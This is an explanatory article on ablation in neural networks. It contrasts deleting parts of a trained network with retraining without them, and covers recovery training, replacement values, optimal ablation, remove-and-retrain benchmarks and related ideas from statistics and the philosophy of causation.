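# Knocking out parts of a trained neural network versus retraining without them

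## Two experiments that go by the name of ablation

In machine learning, ablation is the removal of part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Researchers use the word for two different experiments on neural networks. In one, they delete part of a trained network, leave the rest unchanged and test what remains. In the other, they train a network without the part from the beginning and compare it with a network trained with it. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026), a study of networks that label every position in a sequence, traces the two meanings to different literatures. In interpretability work, which takes trained networks apart to understand them, ablation means deletion. In papers that propose a new network design, it means training without the part, and the results go into an "ablation table".

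Authors do not always make clear which of the two they mean, and the results can differ greatly. From here on, *knock-out* means deleting a part from a trained network and testing the network with no further training. *Retraining without* means training a new network from the start with the part left out or prevented from forming.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. It runs in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's results as its input. One example is the small network that *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained to recognise handwritten digits. Its input is 784 numbers, the brightness of each pixel in a 28 by 28 image. It has a hidden layer of 20 units, a second hidden layer of 10, and 10 outputs, one for each digit. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by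 its weights, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. A last step turns the outputs into probabilities. The network has 15,980 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

A *unit* is one such hidden neuron. In a convolutional network, long the standard kind for images, a small pattern of weights called a filter slides across the picture and produces a map of where the pattern occurs, and the whole map counts as one unit.

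The weights start out random. Training adjusts them to lower the *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, averaged over many examples. A right answer with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.99 adds only 0.01. For each small batch of examples, the training program calculates which way a slight change to each weight would reduce the loss, then shifts all the weights at once. Each weight therefore settles at a value that works well with the values of the other weights at the time, which explains most of the disagreements between the two experiments.

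An epoch is one pass through the training examples. After 100 epochs on 60,000 images, the digit network correctly classified 94.64% of 10,000 new images. Accuracy is easier to interpret than loss but coarser, because it changes only when the network's top answer changes.

Function need not sit in single units. A *direction* is a fixed pattern of activity across the units of a layer, written as a list of numbers *d* with length one. If *a* is the layer's activity on some input, the amount of the pattern present is the product *a·d*, and subtracting it gives the activity with the direction removed:

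*a′* = *a* − (*a·d*)*d*

Suppose three units have activity (2, 1, 3) and the direction *d* is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activity along *d* is 2, and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3). The first two units have changed, but neither is zero. Removing a single unit is the special case in which *d* has a one in that unit's place and zeros everywhere else.

Most large language models are transformers, which handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. Each layer computes something from these lists and adds the result back to them, so at any depth a token's list equals its starting value plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is the *residual stream*. An *attention head* moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of proportions over that token and the earlier ones, mixes information from them in those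 proportions, and adds the mixture to the stream. Each layer contains many heads side by side, along with a block of ordinary units. Transformers also have normalization steps, which rescale activity to a standard average and spread.

Heads, layers and normalization steps are *modules*, meaning parts that designers chose to put in the architecture. The role of a particular unit or direction emerges in training, so it is much easier to leave a module out of a new network than a unit or direction with a given role.

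### Knocking out a part

In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) describe the interpretability version as "simulating model inference with the component disabled". Inference here means running the trained network with its weights fixed. Here is how it works in the digit network.

1. Train the network and record its accuracy on the test images.
2. Pick a hidden unit and set all of its incoming weights to zero. Its output is then zero for every image. (Meyes and colleagues had trained the network without biases, the constants that many networks add to each unit's sum, so this amounts to deleting the unit.)
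3. Run the same test images through the damaged network, with every other weight as it was.
4. Take the difference in performance as the cost of the knock-out, restore the unit, and go on to the next one.

The effect of knocking out a unit varied widely in this network. Knocking out unit 12 of the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, but by less than 10 points on four others. Knocking out unit 6 lowered overall accuracy by only 1.4 points, and three more of the 20 units had similarly small effects. Knocking out unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but *raised* accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had led the network to misclassify a few 5s in exchange for getting more of the other digits right, and that the knock-out partly reversed this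 trade-off.

These figures come from a single training run. A run started from different random weights would produce another set of 20 units, and possibly none of them would match unit 12.

The same procedure works on larger parts. To knock out an attention head, a researcher replaces its output with zeros, which removes one term from the residual stream, and the later layers use the altered sum. Replacements other than zero are possible, and the choice affects the result. The experiment takes little compute because nothing needs training. Testing all 20 units of the first hidden layer one at a time means running 200,000 images through the network.

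### Retraining without the part

Architecture papers ask about modules that their authors have proposed or borrowed, and the procedure starts before there is a trained network to damage.

1. Write down the full architecture and train it.
2. Write down the same architecture minus the module. Some authors enlarge what is left, to keep the number of weights the same.
3. Start the reduced network from random weights and train it on the same data for the same length of time.
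4. Test both networks on the same examples and enter the two scores in the table, one row for each variant.

The reduced network never depended on the missing module, and its weights could adjust throughout training to reach a low loss some other way. Any remaining gap in loss between it and the full network measures how much worse the network does when trained without the module.

This takes far more computation. Doing it for each of the 20 units of the digit network would take 20 training runs of 100 epochs, or 120 million image presentations compared with the 200,000 above, and each presentation takes more computation in training than in testing. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights also end up with slightly different scores, so a small gap in an ablation table means little without repeated runs, which add further computation.

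Retraining without a part is also harder to define when the part is learned rather than designed. A designer can simply omit a normalization step. Retraining with 19 units in the first hidden layer doesn't omit "unit 12" in the same sense, because whatever that unit did in the old network may be done by any of the 19, or spread across several. To train a network without a learned function, a researcher has to stop the function from forming, typically by adding a penalty to the loss.

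A bridge shows why the two experiments can give different answers. Removing a pier from a standing bridge makes the deck collapse, but engineers can design a new bridge for the same crossing without that pier, using longer spans and deeper girders to carry the same traffic.

The gap between the two experiments can be nearly as large in neural networks. Tian removed the blocks that widen the stretch of sequence a network's convolutions cover. On simulated genetic data, knocking the blocks out hurt performance 8.3 times as much as retraining without them, and on real human genomes it hurt performance 16.1 times as much.

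### Recovery training

A third design, *recovery training*, falls between the two. Researchers knock a part out of a trained network, train what remains for a while, and test again. The remaining weights start at the values they learned while the part was present, but further training can change them.

Meyes and colleagues tried it on VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers of weights, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They picked the two layers where damage had hurt classification most. In one experiment, they deleted a quarter of a layer's filters, froze the weights of the layers before it, and let the later layers train for five epochs. In another, they deleted a random quarter of the filters, trained for at least five epochs until accuracy stopped improving, deleted another random quarter, and so on.

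Because the random draws could pick filters that were already deleted, two rounds remove about 44% of the layer on average instead of 50%, and it takes about six rounds to pass 80%. Meyes and colleagues report that a single episode of recovery training restored most of the lost accuracy, even with as much as 80% of a layer's filters deleted.

That is strong evidence that the network could do without most of those filters once the later layers had adjusted. It is weaker evidence about a network that never had them, because the surviving weights had already been fully trained with the filters in place and may still reflect some of what the filters contributed.

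Engineers use the same sequence, called pruning and fine-tuning, to shrink networks, and there researchers have compared it with retraining. Tian's review of earlier work includes a finding that smaller architectures trained from scratch can match pruned and fine-tuned ones. In those cases, at least, starting from the larger network helped little.

### Where the word comes from

In surgery, ablation means removing tissue, and physiologists turned the operation into an experiment. In the early nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens used it to test phrenology, Franz Joseph Gall's doctrine that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain. W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology* recounts that Flourens cut defined areas out of animals' brains, including the cerebellum because Gall had called it the seat of sexual feeling. He nursed the animals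 back to health before drawing conclusions, so that he would not mistake the shock of surgery for a permanent loss. Meyes and colleagues explicitly borrow their method from this tradition, which later came to include lesions, silencing and gene knockouts.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, is usually credited with bringing the word "ablation" into the field, in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems that he gave in 1974 and published in 1975. Writers on AI method were citing the tutorial for the term by the late 1980s. The experiment itself is much older than computers, and a colleague may have used the word in AI before Newell did.

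Ablation was a natural fit for speech research. Programs such as Hearsay, which Reddy, Erman and colleagues (1973) presented in *The Hearsay Speech Understanding System*, had to combine several kinds of knowledge, about sounds, grammar and the subject under discussion. Engineers had built each component by hand but still could not tell how much it added to the whole program's performance. They could find out by removing it and running the rest.

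The method required the system to degrade gracefully, meaning that it kept working, though less well, when a component was missing. Many AI programs of the period stopped working altogether. The remedy was to replace the component with a cruder one, such as an exhaustive search instead of a sophisticated strategy for choosing what to try next. Interpretability researchers face a similar choice when they decide what to replace a unit's output with.

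For programs of that kind, one word was enough for both experiments, because deleting the grammar component from a finished program gave exactly the same code as writing the program without one, as long as nobody retuned the other components. The two experiments are not equivalent for a trained network, because the weights that remain after a knock-out were learned while the missing part was still there.

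## Necessary to this network, or to any network of its kind

Researchers often call a part of a network necessary when knocking it out makes the network fail. "Necessary" can refer to any of four claims of very different strength. Knock-outs, recovery training and retraining provide evidence about different claims, so it helps to state exactly what each experiment measures.

### Three costs and four claims

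Split the weights of a trained network into two groups: *a*, the weights that belong to the part, and *b*, all the others. Suppose training has ended at the values *a\** and *b\**, with loss *L*(*a\**, *b\**). Write *L*₀(*b*) for the loss of the reduced network, which lacks the part and has only the weights *b*. Then:

*K* = *L*₀(*b\**) − *L*(*a\**, *b\**)

*F* = *L*₀(*b*_F) − *L*(*a\**, *b\**)

*R* = *L*₀(*b*_R) − *L*(*a\**, *b\**)

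The knock-out cost *K*, the recovery cost *F* and the retraining cost *R* differ only in the values of the remaining weights. *K* leaves them at *b\**. *F* uses *b*_F, the values they reach when training continues from *b\** without the part. *R* uses *b*_R, the values they reach when the reduced network is trained from a random start. In Tian's experiment on simulated genetic data, *K* was 0.351 and *R* was 0.042, measured as lost accuracy instead of added loss.

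The four claims, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. This network fails without the part. *K* measures this directly, for the replacement value and the test inputs that the researcher chose.
2. This network cannot recover through further training. A large *F* supports the claim for the kind and amount of training that the researcher tried.
3. Networks trained the same way without the part do worse. A large *R* supports the claim if it holds up over several random starts.
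4. No setting of the reduced architecture's weights would match the full network. A training experiment can refute this claim but cannot establish it.

The last claim is that no set of reduced weights has a low enough loss, so a single such set refutes it, however the researcher found it. Either a low *K* or a low *R* can therefore refute it. A high *R* shows only that a few training runs, from a few random starting points, failed to find good weights. A longer run, another learning rate or a better starting point might have succeeded. Positional embeddings, which mark each token's place in a transformer's input, are an example. Removing them from a trained model and then training it briefly can work better than training without them from the start.

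To show that a reduced network cannot do a task, a researcher needs an argument that covers every possible setting of its weights. Tian made such an argument for a labelling task, using the known process that generates the data to calculate an upper limit on the accuracy of any predictor that sees only nine neighbouring positions. When labels rarely switch, the limit is 0.548, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.976 for the best possible predictor that sees the whole sequence. Trained networks confined to nine positions came within about 0.001 of their limits, so their low accuracy came from missing information rather than poor training.

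It is easy to mistake evidence that a trained network relies on a part for evidence that any network of its kind needs that part. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, object to this inference in the case of units that respond mostly to one class of image. Knocking out such a unit tests a network that had the unit throughout training, so it cannot show whether networks need to develop such units.

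### Two units that carry the same signal

A network with two weights is enough to show how the claims differ. Two units both output the input *x*, whose mean square is 1. The network's output is *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*, and the target is *x*. The mean squared error is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)², so any weights that add up to 1 fit exactly. Training could end at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (3, −2), and these three networks give identical outputs on every input.

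Knocking out unit 1 leaves the output *w*₂*x*. The error is (*w*₂ − 1)*x*, which equals −*w*₁*x*, so *K* = *w*₁². A network trained without unit 1 learns *w*₂ = 1, so *R* = 0 whatever the first network's weights were.

| Trained weights | *K*, unit 1 | *K*, unit 2 | *K*, both units | *R*, unit 1 | *R*, both units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
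| (3, −2) | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Recovery training also eventually brings the increase in loss from removing unit 1 to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent reduces the distance between *w*₂ and 1 by a fifth. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), ten steps cut the loss from 0.25 to 0.003. Starting from (3, −2), thirty steps cut it from 9 to less than 0.0001.

Unit 1 is therefore necessary in the first sense, with *K* ranging from 0.25 to 9, but unnecessary in the other three senses. *K* varies only with which of many equally good solutions training happened to reach, not with the task or what the networks compute. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, would favour the even split among these solutions. In the third network, removing unit 1 alone does nine times as much damage as removing both units, because unit 2's weight of −2 had been cancelling an excess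 from unit 1.

Removing both units, however, leaves no weights to train, and the output is always zero. All three costs then equal 1, and all four claims hold.

### The order of the three costs

Under ideal conditions, the costs always fall in the same order:

0 ≤ *R* ≤ *F* ≤ *K*

The conditions are strict. Training and evaluation must use the same loss on the same data. The architectures must be nested, so that every reduced network is also a full network in which the part contributes nothing. Training the full network and training the reduced one from scratch must both reach the lowest loss available to them. Recovery training need not reach the lowest loss, but it must never raise the loss. Finally, the knocked-out network must itself be a member of the reduced family, meaning a network that some setting of the reduced architecture's weights would produce. Each inequality then takes one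 step:

- 0 ≤ *R*, because the full architecture includes every reduced network, so its lowest loss cannot be higher than theirs.
- *R* ≤ *F*, because recovery training ends at some reduced network, and retraining has found the best of them.
- *F* ≤ *K*, because recovery training starts at the knocked-out network and only lowers its loss.

If recovery training also reaches the lowest loss, then *F* = *R*, as in the two-unit example. A gap between them means that starting from the old weights kept recovery training from reaching that loss.

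Real experiments break every one of these conditions. Imperfect optimization can violate each inequality. If training of the full two-unit network stops at weights that add up to 0.9, its loss is 0.01, while a fully trained reduced network reaches 0, so *R* = −0.01. If recovery training uses a learning rate of 1.1, every step overshoots and increases the distance between *w*₂ and 1 by 20%, so *F* rises above *K*. If retraining from scratch gets stuck at a higher loss than recovery training from the old weights reaches, *R* exceeds *F*.

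The guarantee also fails for test loss. A part may have helped the network memorise its training examples, which lowers the loss on those and can raise it on new ones. Both *K* and *R* can therefore be negative in test results, which researchers usually report.

The replacement value matters as well. Setting a unit to zero gives a network in the reduced family. Setting it to its average does so only if the rest of the network can supply the same constant. If a unit outputs nearly 5 on every input, replacing its output with 5 barely affects performance, but a reduced network without biases may be unable to produce that constant, so *R* can be larger than *K*.

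Replacing the unit's value with its value from another, randomly chosen input adds noise. In the two-unit example, if *x* averages zero and *x′* is the value from the other input, the error becomes *w*₁(*x′* − *x*) and the mean squared error doubles to 2*w*₁². The figures for the three networks are now 2, 0.5 and 18. Half of each figure comes from the added noise and half from the lost signal. No fixed setting of the reduced network's weights produces this noisy network, so recovery training does not start from it and the argument for *F* ≤ *K* no longer applies.

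### The same distinction in statistics

Statisticians have the same disagreement about input variables. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (models that average many decision trees), is a common way to measure how much a fitted model depends on a variable. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each row gets another row's value, and measures how much the fitted model's loss rises. This knocks out the variable by replacing its values with noise. The alternative is to refit the model without the variable, which corresponds to retraining a network without one of its parts.

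In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) tested permutation importance on simulated data, where the outcome was a sum of ten variables with known weights plus a little noise. Variables 1 to 5 all had weight 1, and variable 9 had weight 1.2. When all ten variables were independent, permutation ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When variables 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation still ranked the variables correctly for the linear models, but for the forests and neural networks it ranked those two above the other variables of equal weight, and frequently above variable 9.

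Their explanation is extrapolation. If two variables rise and fall together, the training data contain no rows in which one is high and the other low, but shuffling one column creates many such rows. In a model that includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling produces pregnant men. The model's predictions for these rows depend on how that kind of model behaves far from its training data. Forests average over distant examples that differ in both variables, and the predictions of neural networks vary widely from one training run to the next. Either way, the loss rises for reasons that have little to do with the variable. The same worry applies to changing a unit's activity in a neural network, since later layers receive combinations that never occurred in training.

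For a linear model, which extrapolates correctly when the truth is linear, Hooker and Mentch derive both costs. If the fitted weight on a variable is β, then the summed squared error rises on average by

- 2β² Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² when the analyst shuffles the variable, and
- approximately β² Σδ² when the analyst refits without it,

where *x̄* is the variable's average and δ is the part of *x* that the other variables cannot predict. The two-unit example is the extreme case. Each unit predicts the other perfectly, so δ is zero and refitting costs nothing, whatever the weights. Shuffling costs 2*w*₁² per example, as before.

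Refitting the model can change an analysis. On hourly records from a bicycle-sharing scheme, shuffling the temperature values without refitting made temperature look important, while shuffling them and then fitting a new model made it look quite unimportant. Hooker and Mentch note that an analyst who screened variables by shuffling alone might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

They recommend refitting as one of several remedies, and the extrapolation problem they identify is real. But refitting measures something different. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that the increase in error after refitting without a variable depends on two models, so it does not measure how much either of them relies on that variable. They call this increase algorithm reliance, because the two models share only the fitting algorithm. Model reliance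 is their term for the increase in error when a variable is scrambled in one fixed model. An analyst deciding whether to keep collecting a variable needs algorithm reliance, while an auditor judging a model already in use needs model reliance.

A third option keeps the model fixed but avoids impossible rows. Conditional model reliance, which Fisher and colleagues also define, scrambles a variable only among rows that agree on all the others. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as one remedy for extrapolation. However, it can miss a variable that the model relies on. In the two-unit network, unit 1 always has the same output as unit 2, so scrambling unit 1 among inputs that agree on unit 2 changes nothing. Conditional reliance on unit 1 is therefore zero even in the network (1, 0), whose output depends only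 on unit 1. The measure captures only the information that a variable shares with no other, so it is closer to *R* than to *K*, although it involves no retraining.

Fisher and colleagues' main proposal bears on the strongest of the four claims. They consider every model in a class, for example all linear models, whose loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's loss. They call this the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event. They measure a model's reliance on a variable by dividing its loss with that variable scrambled by its ordinary loss, so a model that ignores the variable scores exactly 1. *Model class reliance* is the range of these scores within the set.

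If the lowest reliance in the set is well above 1, then no model that ignores the variable is in the set. This means no model in the class can ignore the variable and still perform within the chosen margin, regardless of where particular training runs ended. If the highest reliance is close to 1, no good model gains much from the variable, and analysts can drop it with little loss in performance. The two-unit example gives the least informative result possible. Its ordinary loss is zero, so reliance must be measured as a difference instead of a ratio, and reliance on unit 1 ranges from 0, for the weights (0, 1), to arbitrarily large values.

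Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending whose workings they could not inspect. They concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them were probably not its dominant factors. Their computations work for linear models and some related classes, but they acknowledge that calculating the range for neural networks remains an open problem. The most direct way to establish the fourth claim is therefore unavailable for neural networks.

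### Removing pixels and retraining

The best-known use of retraining as a check on knock-outs also concerns inputs. Attribution methods score each pixel of an image by how much it influenced a network's decision. To test them, researchers used to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and see how far the trained network's accuracy fell. A steep fall was supposed to mean that the method had found the pixels that mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the fall could come simply from showing the network images unlike any it had trained on. (The lead author is Sara Hooker. Mentch's co-author is Giles Hooker.) Their benchmark, ROAR, for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

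1. Train a network and use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels with the average colour, and do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks from random weights on each altered training set, five for each setting.
4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution method did.

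As controls, they also removed pixels chosen at random and pixels chosen by a simple edge detector. Neither method uses the network.

A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. As a control, replacing a random 90% of pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Accuracy therefore fell by about 76 percentage points without retraining and 13 with it, so most of the original network's drop came from the unfamiliar images rather than from missing information.

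Hooker and colleagues showed the same problem in a small artificial test where the informative inputs were known. They generated data with 16 inputs, four of which carried information about the label, and removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all twelve (75% of the inputs) were gone and informative ones were being removed. All 16 inputs shared a source of random noise, so the fitted model could use the useless inputs to cancel the noise in the other four. Deleting some of the useless inputs upset this cancellation, much as deleting unit 1 from (3, −2) does.

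Three standard attribution methods did no better than random removal under ROAR, though all three had appeared to work when the network was not retrained. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

Hooker and colleagues concede that the network they test is not the one the attribution method explained. They argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too. That seems right, but when inputs are redundant, accuracy can hold up after retraining even if the removed pixels did matter to the original network. In the network (1, 0), a perfectly accurate attribution method would identify unit 1, but the retrained network would use unit 2 instead, so the method would get the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues respond to redundancy by removing pixels at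 several levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which comes only once every copy has been removed.

Another objection is that the retrained network can learn from the removal itself. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the pattern of blanked-out pixels can reveal the class. If objects of one class appear on the left and objects of another on the right, a sensible attribution method blanks out the left side for one class and the right side for the other. A retrained network can then read the class from the position of the hole, and its high accuracy counts against the method. The paper proposes filling the gaps with noisy values interpolated from neighbouring pixels, but *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this works only for images.

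Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more basic flaw. Before running the benchmark, they blurred the attribution maps. Blurring uses no knowledge of the network or the image, so it cannot add information about how the network decides. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a second simple filter did so in 74. The interpolation remedy did not help, since the two filters then improved the score in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons.

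The shape of the removed area explains this. Song and colleagues blanked out either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle in photographs of birds. With half the image missing, retrained networks scored 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can make up for scattered gaps but not for a solid one. A good ROAR score may therefore mean only that a method produces compact patches.

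*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) raises two more objections, one about replacement values and one about the amount of computation. Many attribution methods measure a pixel's influence relative to a baseline, and replacing a removed pixel with a value other than that baseline can bias the result. In the original ROAR experiments, one method measured influence relative to a black image, while the benchmark filled removed pixels with the average colour. Those experiments also took 2,700 training runs, because Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets.

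These objections undermine the use of *R* as a score for explanations of one particular network, because a retrained network's accuracy depends on the training method and on how much information about the label survives in the altered data. They do not make the older test valid, since a 76-point drop that retraining mostly reverses is still mostly an artefact.

### Overdetermined effects

The redundancy problem has an older version in law and philosophy. A court deciding whether an act caused a harm usually considers whether the harm would have happened "but for" the act. Counterfactual theories of causation in philosophy, of which David Lewis's from 1973 is the best known, start from the same idea. The test fails when an effect is overdetermined, meaning that it has two causes and each would have been enough alone. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed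 by itself. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so by the but-for test neither fire caused the loss. The Minnesota Supreme Court dealt with roughly this situation in 1920, after a fire from a railway engine had merged with another. It held the railway company liable if its fire was a substantial element in the damage.

Changing the two-unit network to output whichever unit's value is larger in magnitude produces the same structure. Knocking out either unit doesn't change the loss, because the other still supplies *x*, but knocking out both raises it by 1. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither contributes, even though they are the only source of the network's output.

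Retraining gives the wrong answer in a related case, which philosophers call preemption. If one arsonist burns a house down while a second stands by, ready to light his own fire if the first fails, the first arsonist burned the house even though it would have burned without him. The network (1, 0) is similar when we consider how it was trained. Unit 1 produces the whole output, but if it had been absent from the start, training would have given its job to unit 2. *R* is therefore zero for the only unit that contributes to the output. The knock-out correctly gives *K* = 1 because it holds unit 2 at its actual weight of zero. A knock-out fails when the backup is already active in the trained network, and retraining fails when training could have created one.

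Philosophers have mostly repaired the test by considering causes in groups. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985 that a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that together suffice for the effect. Each fire passes because it is sufficient alone, which makes it necessary to the set that contains only itself. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's later definition lets an investigator hold other factors at chosen settings before removing the one being tested. In a network, this means knocking out a unit while others are already out. Hooker and Mentch similarly conclude that the most reliable check they know of for correlated variables is to remove or shuffle two together and then refit the model.

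The difficulty is the number of groups. The 20 units in the first hidden layer of the digit network that Meyes and colleagues studied form 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. In a network that small, it is feasible to knock out each subset in turn, but not to retrain without each one.

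## What a knock-out changes besides the missing part

After a knock-out, the next layer still multiplies a weight by some number for the missing unit and adds the product to its sum. Deleting a unit therefore means replacing its output with zero. The drop in performance after a knock-out, *K*, so combines the effect of losing the part with the effect of whatever value the researcher put in its place.

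### What goes in the gap

Suppose a unit outputs 5 + *x*, where *x* averages zero and has a mean square of 1. The next layer subtracts 5, so the network outputs *x*, which is also the target, and the error is zero. The error after knocking out the unit varies greatly depending on which of the usual values replaces its output.

| Replacement value | What the cost measures | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
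| Zero | Loss of the unit's whole output, including its average | 26 |
| The unit's average, 5 | Loss of its variation from input to input | 1 |
| Its value on another random input (resampling) | Loss of the variation, plus the effect of a signal that belongs to the wrong input | 2 |
| Its own value plus random noise with three times its spread | Sensitivity to disturbance | 9 |
| The best possible constant, also 5 | Loss that no constant can prevent | 1 |

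Of the error of 26 in the first row, 25 comes from the missing average and 1 from the missing *x*. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in models trained to reason, makes the same distinction. Replacing a head's output with zero removes both its average and its variation, while replacing it with its average removes only the variation. A network trained without the unit, and with no other source of *x*, would have an error of 1. Zero replacement therefore overstates the error after retraining by a factor of 26 here, while average replacement matches it exactly.

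Adding noise is different because it leaves *x* in the signal, and the error of 9 comes entirely from the noise. Noise with half the unit's spread would produce an error of only 0.25, so the result depends heavily on how much noise the researcher adds.

Replacing a unit's output with its average can also mislead. Suppose a unit outputs 1 or −1 equally often and the next layer takes the absolute value. The result is always 1, so the sign has no effect. But the average is 0, which the unit never outputs, and using it changes the result to 0. Using the unit's value from another input would leave the result at 1. Li and Janson show that the average is the best constant when the error is a squared distance and the later calculation is linear, but most networks are far from linear.

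Some researchers instead use a counterfactual value, the part's value on a matched input that differs only in the detail under study. Li and Janson's main test case uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which a language model should complete with "John". The matched sentence has other names in the same positions. Using a counterfactual value keeps most of the surrounding activity consistent, but someone has to design the pairs for each task. It also leaves some of the original information in place, because the two sentences share most of their words.

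### The best constant

Li and Janson start from a question: how well could this network have done on the task without the part, if nothing else in it changed? Their answer, optimal ablation, holds the part at the single constant that does the least damage:

*a\** = the value of *a* that minimizes E[*L*(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*))]

Here *X* is a random input from the task, *M*(*X*) is the intact network's output, *M*(*X*, *a*) is its output with the part held at *a*, and E is the average over inputs. The damage from the knock-out is the value of this average at *a\**. The loss *L* measures how far the damaged network's probabilities are from the intact network's, not from the right answers, so the damage cannot be negative. No formula gives *a\**, so Li and Janson start from the part's average value and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

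No replacement chosen without regard to the current input can have a lower expected loss than the constant *a\**. The expected loss of such a replacement is a weighted average of the expected losses of individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member, which is the loss of *a\**. This applies to replacement with zero, the average or a resampled value, but not to noise or counterfactual values, which depend on the current input.

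The method trains one constant and freezes every weight, so it is a very small amount of recovery training. Under the ideal conditions set out earlier, the optimal knock-out cost lies between *R* and the cost of replacing the part with zero, provided that the remaining network has biases that can supply the constant and all the costs use the same loss.

Li and Janson divide the damage from a knock-out into deletion, the loss of information about the input, and "spoofing", the effect of false information. Consider a classifier that relies on one part to tell two inputs apart and always gives one class a probability of 1. If the information is deleted, its lowest possible loss is 0.69, from giving each class a probability of 0.5. Replacing the part's value with its value from the other input removes the same information, but the classifier then gives the right class a probability of zero, and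 the loss is infinite.

They measured this effect in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. Using the sentences about names, they knocked out each of its 144 attention heads and 12 blocks of ordinary units, one at a time.

| Replacement value | Mean cost | Optimal cost as a share of this cost (median part) | Rank correlation with counterfactual costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
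| Average | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The mean drop in performance from replacing a part with zero was about 17 times the mean drop from replacing it with the best constant. The importance rankings from zero and counterfactual replacement also agreed only moderately. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the drop under the older methods.

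A head may matter a great deal on ordinary text even if replacing it with its optimal constant barely hurts performance here. The constants were fitted to one narrow kind of sentence, so they can supply anything that a part does in the same way on all of those sentences, such as signalling that a name comes next. Li and Janson also acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms that the network did not previously use for the task, and that for some parts every constant carries some false information.

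In a second comparison, on the larger GPT-2 XL, noise identified the layers involved less clearly than a constant did. To find where the model recalls a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, researchers disturb its representation of the words "Eiffel Tower", then restore one part's original output and see how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. Averaged over many such facts, noise reduced the probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the best constant reduced it to 8.7%. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. In the middle layers, average recovery was lower with the constant (1.7%) than with noise (7.0%).

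### Does the choice always matter?

Sometimes it makes little difference whether a knock-out replaces a part's output with zeros or with an average. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the five attention heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for school mathematics problems. Replacing their outputs with zeros lowered the score on those problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36.3%, with standard deviations of about 6 to 7 points. Knocking out five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

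In other cases, the choice of replacement value changes the conclusion. A few activations in large language models are enormous and nearly constant. Replacing them with zero wrecks the model, while replacing them with their average does almost nothing. In preliminary experiments, *Thinking Sparks!* often found little difference between groups of heads with average replacement, so it used zeros for its main results. It interprets those results only as evidence of what happens under complete removal.

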